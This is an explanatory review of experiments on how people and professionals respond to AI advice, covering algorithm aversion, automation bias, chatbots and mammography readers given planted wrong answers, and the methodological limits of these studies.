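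MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders, rather than the participants, rated each task on capability and need for individual treatment. This weakens the analysis, because the coders' ideas about where people dislike AI may have influenced their ratings, which would make the theory fit better than it should.

Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. People who say they would welcome an AI's help may therefore act on it less than their answers suggest.

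### Whether resistance is fading

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. On average, participants were mildly averse to AI (*d* = −0.21). In the earlier illustration, the AI's rating would be higher 44% of the time. Responses became less negative over the years, especially judgements of competence and performance, and the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. People may have come to trust AI more, but researchers also study different products and tasks now than they did 20 years ago.

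In one analysis, consumers responded worst to robots and other AI with a physical body, but Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms. The two analyses cover different sets of studies, and neither result is a safe basis for predicting how people will treat a robot's advice.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. It used 287 results from over 119,000 people, and its definition of AI includes chatbots. The three analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used different data.

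None of these averages gives a separate estimate of how much weight people give to a chatbot's advice. The newest articles that Qin and colleagues included date from 2022, so their participants had little or no experience of ChatGPT. Li and colleagues list an earlier meta-analysis of chatbots, with 87 results from 18 articles on customer service and similar settings. Its outcomes were attitudes, intentions, satisfaction and adoption, which don't show how much weight people give to the advice, since a customer may be happy to use a shop's chatbot and still check everything it says about refunds.

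### From a preference to a habit

Many of the articles in Qin's analysis study uses of AI other than advice, such as whether job applicants find automated interviews fair or how diners feel about AI in luxury restaurants. Someone who hates being assessed by a machine may still be willing to take its advice about which job to apply for. A preference for humans in the pooled results therefore does not imply that people will reject a machine's answers.

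Experiments that involve advice are usually short and have low stakes. Dietvorst's laboratory studies took about 20 minutes and paid bonuses of up to $10, while Logg's photograph experiment offered entry into a raffle for $10. The participants had only just encountered the model or algorithm. A driver who has used the same navigation app for five years has seen it succeed and fail hundreds of times, and probably no longer decides each morning whether to follow it. An experiment with a single judgement cannot show how such a habit forms, or whether people who abandon a model after 15 forecasts would return to it a month later.

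Changing only the label isolates the effect of the source, but it also removes most of the differences between human and machine advice. A chatbot's answer may be longer, faster and more fluent than a friend's, and it is available at any hour. Someone who tells a researcher that they prefer human doctors may still ask a chatbot about a rash because the next appointment is in two weeks. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments exaggerate how much people resist AI.

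### What the weighting costs

In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues could calculate how much weight the advice deserved. One group received an estimate from a single person, chosen at random from 314. Another received an estimate from an algorithm that used all 314 people's estimates. Another person is on average as good a judge as oneself, so the best policy is to give that person's estimate about half the weight. The average of 314 people's estimates should get nearly all of it. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Although they gave the algorithm more weight, they fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm (by 0.66) than with the person (by 0.26).

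Experts may make less accurate judgements than lay people because they take less advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

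The evidence that resisting advice made these experts less accurate is thin, however, because Logg and colleagues measured accuracy on only three forecasts, which concerned Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyber attack and the date on which Britain would formally begin to leave the EU. They used the Brier score, a measure of error that runs from 0 to 2, on which always answering 50% scores 0.5. The advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42, an average of 0.68, so always answering 50% would have been more accurate on average. The experiment is better evidence that the experts resisted advice than that resisting good advice made them less accurate.

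*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's *d* (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them led to gains where people were the better judges and losses where the AI was. The losses occurred in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them used systems much weaker than today's.

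People working with a machine can perform worse than the machine alone because they follow its advice too rarely or because they overrule it in the wrong cases, and the pooled scores don't show which mistake they made.

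## Experiments that give the public wrong AI answers

Experimenters test whether people can tell a machine's bad advice from its good advice by planting errors and recording how people respond. Psychologists developed the method in cockpit research in the 1990s and now use it with chatbots.

### Simulated flights

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into a red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that displayed a message when one of these events occurred, with an instruction on how to respond.

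According to Skitka's report to NASA, the eight flights lasted about eight minutes each and contained 100 events, and the aid failed on 12 of them. In six cases it displayed nothing although something had happened, and in the other six it displayed an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always right.

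On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed only 3%, so the events were not hard to spot. Those with the aid also followed an average of 65% of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided these errors just by looking at another part of the same screen.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and those without it to 83.7. According to the article's abstract, students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the 12 planted failures. The aid's correct messages helped students with the other 88 events. If students had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would have stopped being useful overall once it failed on about 20% of events.

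The aid was 94% reliable both in reporting events and in its instructions, but the students' average estimates were only about 81% and 82%, so blind faith in it does not explain these errors well. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more, as one would expect if people defer to shift responsibility. But the students answered these questions after the flights, and some may have described the aid this way because they had noticed how much they relied on it. Skitka also gave a trade magazine a simpler explanation, that people like to take short cuts (Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer*, 2000).

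### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

The students in the simulator could check the aid at a glance, but checking a chatbot's answer to a reasoning problem may take as much work as solving the problem. People are therefore probably more tempted to skip the check.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

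Participants could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) shown next to each problem as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden prompts made it give the correct answer to about half the problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short, confident explanation either way. Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. In total, 1,372 people, including a small extra online sample, gave 9,593 answers.

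The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the many problems on which people never opened the chat. People with the chatbot solved about 51% on average, slightly more than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time. At these rates, it would help overall if it was right on more than about 36% of problems. The threshold is low because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

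Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for people who worked alone. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 26 percentage points with the chatbot and about 20 without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

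Press accounts of these experiments say that people followed wrong answers either about 73% or about 80% of the time, and both figures come from the paper. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, such people followed the wrong answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time.

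Neither figure is a share of all the problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on only 52.8% of those problems, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of the total.

The figures also do not measure how often people gave up a correct answer, because participants did not record an answer before consulting the chatbot. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that, on the problems where people opened the chat, they would otherwise have solved 45.8%, like the group without a chatbot. The overall fall of 14.3 points would then come entirely from the 52.8% of problems where they opened it, a fall of about 27 points on those problems. Wrong advice would therefore have made people miss roughly 59% of the problems they would otherwise have solved there. The true figure could be higher or lower, because people may have opened the chat mostly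 when they were stuck.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, this group solved 32.6% of problems, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on the chatbot more, but the group with 30 seconds opened the chat slightly less often (on 49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%).

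A pooled analysis of all three experiments found that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to reject it and solve the problem. The evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.044), and fewer people would solve the problem in 30 seconds even if their attitude to the chatbot stayed the same. Time pressure clearly made people worse at the problems, but whether it made them more deferential is much less clear. A correct chatbot helped people who were short of time. Those who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems on which it was set to be right, while those who used it once or never solved 34.0% overall.

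The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

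This seems to support the theory that people defer to save effort. But Shaw and Nave always combined the money with feedback, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Feedback would also have taught people that the chatbot was unreliable.

The improvement is less impressive compared with what people could do alone. Everyone also tried one problem without the chatbot, and 64.2% got it right with money and feedback and 42.4% without. When the chatbot was wrong, these figures fell to 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy more in the motivated group (by about 19 percentage points instead of 12), since they had more correct answers to lose. Across all the problems with a chatbot, the motivated group solved 63.3%, almost the same as alone, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time didn't help them on average. It did help the less motivated group somewhat.

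Earlier research on pilots had suggested that motivation matters. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but the researchers' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect.

### Whether the results need a "System 3"

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose adding System 3, reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's head. In what they call "cognitive offloading", a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator for one step of a problem. In "cognitive surrender", the person treats the AI's answer as their own judgement. They consider surrender broader than automation bias because the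 person stops deliberating altogether, but they accept that it can be sensible when the machine is the better judge.

Most of their results can be explained without a third system. People who listen to any adviser will do better when the adviser is right and worse when it is wrong, and the more often they ask, the more closely their scores will follow the adviser's. They will also feel surer of an answer from someone they believe. Twenty-seven years earlier, the students in the flight simulator obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions from an aid that only displayed short messages and did not reason.

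Shaw and Nave's distinctive claim is that people stop thinking, but their experiments do not measure this directly. They count participants as surrendering if they open the chat, get a wrong answer and submit it. This includes people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, as well as people who had already made the same mistake. They count participants as offloading if they reject the wrong answer and solve the problem, even though these participants have done the reasoning themselves instead of handing it over to the AI.

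People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard were generally less likely to. This fits the older accounts, on which the first group would be expected to check answers less and the second group more. Participants reported their trust after the task, so some may have trusted AI more because it seemed to have helped them.

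Shaw and Nave did not compare the chatbot with a person or a textbook that gave the same answers in the same words, so they could not show that artificial reasoning has a special effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems like people, points out that they also did not test whether the chatbot's human-like features cause surrender.

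*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser by text message and could then change their answers. They trusted the chatbot's advice 83% of the time and a human's 65%. However, the human advisers were other participants, who were probably less skilled at arguing than a language model, so the difference could come from what the chatbot wrote as well as from people's beliefs about machines.

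"Cognitive surrender" is still a useful name for unthinking acceptance of an AI's answers. But saved effort, misplaced trust and ordinary advice-taking can explain the results, so there is no need to propose a new part of human cognition.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right, but not whether people were willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

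Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham* and what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always decline to answer. Some of them could also ask an AI model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time. The model probably failed because few people had written about such details online.

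In Study 1a, which had 314 participants, people without the AI said "I don't know" or gave no real answer to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using AI answers recorded in Study 1a. The share of "I don't know" responses was 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

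Studies 2 to 4 added a financial incentive for half the participants, who earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, people in the AI groups saw the AI's answer automatically, as they might at the top of a search results page.

| Study | Money for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
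|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, when no money was at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% when people had access to the AI. About half of this increase matched a fall in "I don't know" responses, and the other half matched a fall in correct answers. Many participants must therefore have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

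Average confidence in the same groups rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100. People without the AI were quite well calibrated, since they got 28% of the questions right. With it, they got 10% right.

When Study 4 displayed the AI answers automatically and offered no money, participants got 7% right, little better than if they had copied every answer they saw. Copying would have got at least 1 in 18 right on average, or about 6%, because the researchers had recorded three AI answers to each question and accepted one of the three about the colour of a turtle, "green", as correct.

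Financial incentives helped only a little. In Study 2, people who could choose whether to consult the AI did so on 4.93 of the six questions when paid and 5.44 when unpaid. In Study 3, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. They also got more answers right when paid, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI. At the rates in Study 2, someone with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over six questions under the payment rule, and someone without it about 7 cents. Declining every question would have cost nothing, so people guessed too readily even without an AI.

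Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The predicted interaction did not appear in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, money raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In relative terms, the rise was much larger with the AI, because it started from only 2%. Money and access to AI seem to have acted largely independently, and even people who had the AI could be more cautious when mistakes cost them something.

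Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. That is possible, but they did not vary how the answers were written, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of a general belief that AI is reliable.

### Whether people had reason to expect a good tool

Following wrong advice is reasonable if one has good reason to think it is right. People who have used chatbots know that they often answer factual questions correctly, and few participants could have guessed that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these newer models were often right, though all three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle. Someone used to those systems could sensibly have expected a useful answer.

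Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the AI in their experiments was usually wrong, so the fall in "I don't know" responses cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This does not really answer the objection, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person can know at the time, and participants could not look up how reliable the AI was. Under the payment rule, participants should have given any answer they thought was more than 50% likely to be right, so those who expected the AI to be right most of the time should almost never have said "I don't know".

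They also point out that people gave up correct answers. This shows how much the advice hurt accuracy, but not that accepting it was unreasonable, since even someone who is right to defer will sometimes give up a correct answer. The effect of payment is better evidence that people deferred too easily. The AI's answers were the same with and without payment, so some people must have had doubts they could have acted on but ignored when no money was at stake.

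Jones and colleagues compared a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer with one that always argued for the right answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that was always right. Without this feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, which suggests that participants did not notice which chatbot was accurate.

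Trust was usually high in the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This supports the view that participants arrive expecting a good tool. It also suggests that they can correct this expectation quickly when told the right answers, but not from the chatbot's arguments alone. But the questions were very hard. In a preliminary test, 90 students choosing between two options got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People should be better at noticing mistakes on subjects they know something about, although those who know a subject well have less need to ask.

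### Good medical answers that did not help

In all these experiments the participant got a complete question and usually a single answer that was easy to copy. People who ask a chatbot about their health have to decide what to tell it, and it may reply with several possibilities. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a randomised trial of this with 1,298 members of the public and no planted errors.

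Participants read descriptions of medical situations and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they liked. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

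Much of the benefit disappeared in the conversations. People often left out important symptoms, so the models had less information than when the researchers gave them the full description. The models also mentioned right and wrong possibilities together, and people often failed to include a relevant condition in their final answer even when the model had named it.

More trust in the chatbot would not fix the last of these failures, although it looks like under-reliance. A patient who receives one right suggestion and two wrong ones has to choose among them, and she asked the chatbot because she did not know enough to do that. Nor would more trust supply a symptom she forgot to mention.

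## Experiments that give professionals wrong AI advice

Researchers have tested professionals, mostly in medicine, by giving them wrong AI advice. Doctors can catch many medical mistakes that a patient would miss, so they might follow wrong advice less often. Teaching them how AI systems fail might protect them further.

### Doctors with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors could see the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers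 put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against them, then chose a top diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. The findings, the top diagnosis and the next steps each earned one point for a partly correct or reasonable answer and two for the best one. A doctor who settled on the wrong disease could therefore still score for mentioning the right one or suggesting a useful test.

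Doctors given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given planted errors scored 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 percentage points. The trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model that allows for other influences on the scores. The effect on the top diagnosis was larger. Doctors given unchanged recommendations got it right in 90.5% of cases and those given planted errors in 76.1%, a raw difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted difference of 18.3 (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

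These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the second group received good advice on half its cases. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three cases with good advice, they chose the right top diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, a fall of 29 points. If the errors misled only the roughly 70% who consulted the chatbot, the fall among them was about 41 points, though this estimate is rough because those doctors may have been less certain to begin with.

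All the doctors in the trial had taken the training course. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, so the trial does not show that the training was useless.

The trial also does not show how much harm the wrong advice did compared with having no AI, because the control group had a chatbot with no planted errors. If the doctors would have got 75% of the top diagnoses right on their own in the three altered cases, roughly half of the 29-point gap would be missed help and half would be harm. If they would have got only 62% right, the wrong advice did no harm.

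### Whether it matters that the advice came from an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads "known migraine" in a referral letter might overlook a brain haemorrhage, and nobody would call that automation bias.

To separate the effect of the machine label from the effect of the wrong information, a trial would need another group of doctors who received the same wrong recommendations in the same words but believed that a colleague had written them. If they did better than the doctors who believed the advice came from a machine, the difference would measure the effect of that belief, whereas equally poor results would mean that the wrong information itself was the cause. Comparing both groups with doctors who received no advice would show how much harm each version did. Logg and colleagues changed only the label in this way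 and found that members of the public preferred algorithmic advice, but this may not be true of doctors.

The objection is correct about what the trial can prove, but a hospital still has reason to worry about the result, because a chatbot can offer advice on every case at any hour, which few colleagues could do. But if a colleague's note would mislead doctors just as easily, a course on the weaknesses of language models will address only a small part of the problem. Qazi's group has since tested a different remedy, a behavioural nudge, with 72 doctors (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

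### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

The best-known evidence on the effect of experience predates current language models. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard system that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes below come from a press release by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

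| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. The inexperienced radiologists agreed with about 80% of the right suggestions and misread about 80% of the mammograms with wrong ones. If most of those mistakes matched the AI's suggestion, they followed it almost equally often whether it was right or wrong. The very experienced radiologists could partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but still misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. There were only five radiologists in that group, with an average of more than 15 years of experience.

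If we apply these rates to the last 40 mammograms, the three groups got about 62%, 64% and 71% right overall. Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have got 70% right, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as the AI alone.

It was reasonable for the radiologists to follow the suggestions at first. If someone considers every level of accuracy equally likely and then sees ten right suggestions in a row, the probability that the next one is right is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. The radiologists had no warning that the system would do much worse on the next 40. They never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, as in Qazi's trial.

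In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. They read the same scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI was a commercial program and its errors were real, but the researchers chose the scans so that half had at least one false alarm from the program.

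At the sites of the AI's false alarms, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for these findings 21 times with the AI, up from 9 without it. The three most experienced specialists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the AI. Three people are too few to show that specialists are unaffected by false alarms, but the difference between the two groups was large.

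The program also helped the inexperienced readers most. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. Accepting some false alarms may be worthwhile for a junior doctor if it means missing no aneurysms.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's findings for legal reasons even when they doubted them. This supports the theory that people sometimes defer to AI to avoid blame.

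### False alarms and missed cancers

The specialists' resistance to false alarms may not protect them when the AI misses something. Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested this with ten mammogram readers, 60 cases and a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that the readers working alone caught a median of 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, but 39% when they read the same cases with the AI six weeks later.

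On the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI, but only two did with it, even though it highlighted three areas. The tool showed readers a suspicion score for each area (here 35%, 35% and 10%), and the low scores may have reassured them.

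The readers in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) had considerable experience with mammograms but little with AI. When the AI had missed a cancer, eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) per second, slightly fewer than the 0.47 recorded without AI. This difference is consistent with a less careful search, but it is small compared with the fall in detection.

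All the readers worked without the AI first and with it second, which complicates the comparison. If they had become less willing to call women back for more tests by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women even without the AI. Kim and colleagues mixed the order of the conditions, so their results are less open to this explanation, but they did not include scans on which the program missed an aneurysm.

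The rarity of the disease may help explain why false alarms and misses have different effects. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose a program detects 95% of aneurysms and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it will flag 19 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 49 of the 980 without one, so 72% of its alarms will be false. Of the 932 people it doesn't flag, only one will have an aneurysm. A specialist who knows this has good reason to doubt an alarm and to relax when there is none. Many of Kim's readers assumed the program's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook.

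Other work also suggests that experience helps. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and found automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where researchers deliberately gave them wrong AI advice without an explanation. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, seeing an AI's list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to give those diagnoses, though attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) were reluctant to adopt them. The list was wrong in half the cases. Such reluctance is not always good judgement, because a doctor who ignores the list avoids its errors but gains nothing when it is right.

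### Doctors who saw whether their patients recovered

In practice, doctors may find out later whether an AI's advice was good. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors can learn from this feedback that an AI is wrong. They recruited doctors through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks.

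Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the classification, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

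| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

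The doctors followed the classification when they gave out the drug, and they still believed it after 60 patients. In the first experiment, their average rating for the "less sensitive" group was almost exactly right, but they overestimated how well the drug worked in the group the AI had favoured.

This feedback is much harder to use than the feedback in a quiz. A participant who learns the correct answer to a logic problem knows at once that the chatbot was wrong. But the doctors could learn little from one "highly sensitive" patient who failed to recover, because even a good drug sometimes fails, so they had to compare recovery rates across many patients.

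In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions also made the classification look right. At the average rates in the table, a doctor gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, and about 14 in the second. A doctor who noticed this difference might conclude that the AI was right, when in fact more of the first group recovered because she had treated more of them. She would have to compare only the patients who received the drug to discover the error, since about 70% of them recovered in each group.

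This cannot explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctor did. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people overestimate a treatment when they often use it and often see recoveries. A typical doctor in this experiment would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and about 8 other patients recover after taking the drug. To see that the drug was useless, she needed to look at the 25 or so patients she had left untreated, who recovered just as often.

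Only part of the error in the second experiment comes from deference to the AI, because the doctors rated the useless drug 47 out of 100 even for patients whom the AI had called less sensitive. The gap of about 20 points between their ratings for the two groups of patients is a better measure of the classification's effect. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, although it did not explicitly attribute the classification to an AI. That fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that the source of wrong information may not matter much.

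Vinas and colleagues concede that following the classification may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease, they may have assumed that someone had validated the system, and their training encourages them to follow established protocols. A system tested on thousands of patients would deserve more trust than one doctor's impression of 60. This is a fair defence of treating the two groups differently. It doesn't justify rating a useless drug 68, because the AI had only sorted the patients and the instructions said nobody had yet proved the drug effective.

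At the end of the first experiment, the doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Doctors who rated it higher did not follow its classification significantly more when giving out the drug, and neither did doctors with more positive attitudes to AI in general.

### Pilots and security professionals

Professionals outside medicine vary in how they respond to machine advice. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more, so skill may help little if people do not use it to check. The national security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to advice of any kind.

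Expertise can therefore make people defer less without making them better at judging when to defer. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study are better evidence that expertise helps, because they rejected more of the wrong suggestions than their junior colleagues did, but no more of the right ones.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a similar advantage among physicians, who used an AI's explanations to check their own thinking more than laypeople did. But the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

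### Planted errors and ordinary practice

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Qazi's second group received planted errors in 50% of cases, and Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions for 30% of the last 40 mammograms. In the Nottingham study, the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, partly because the AI product was simulated.

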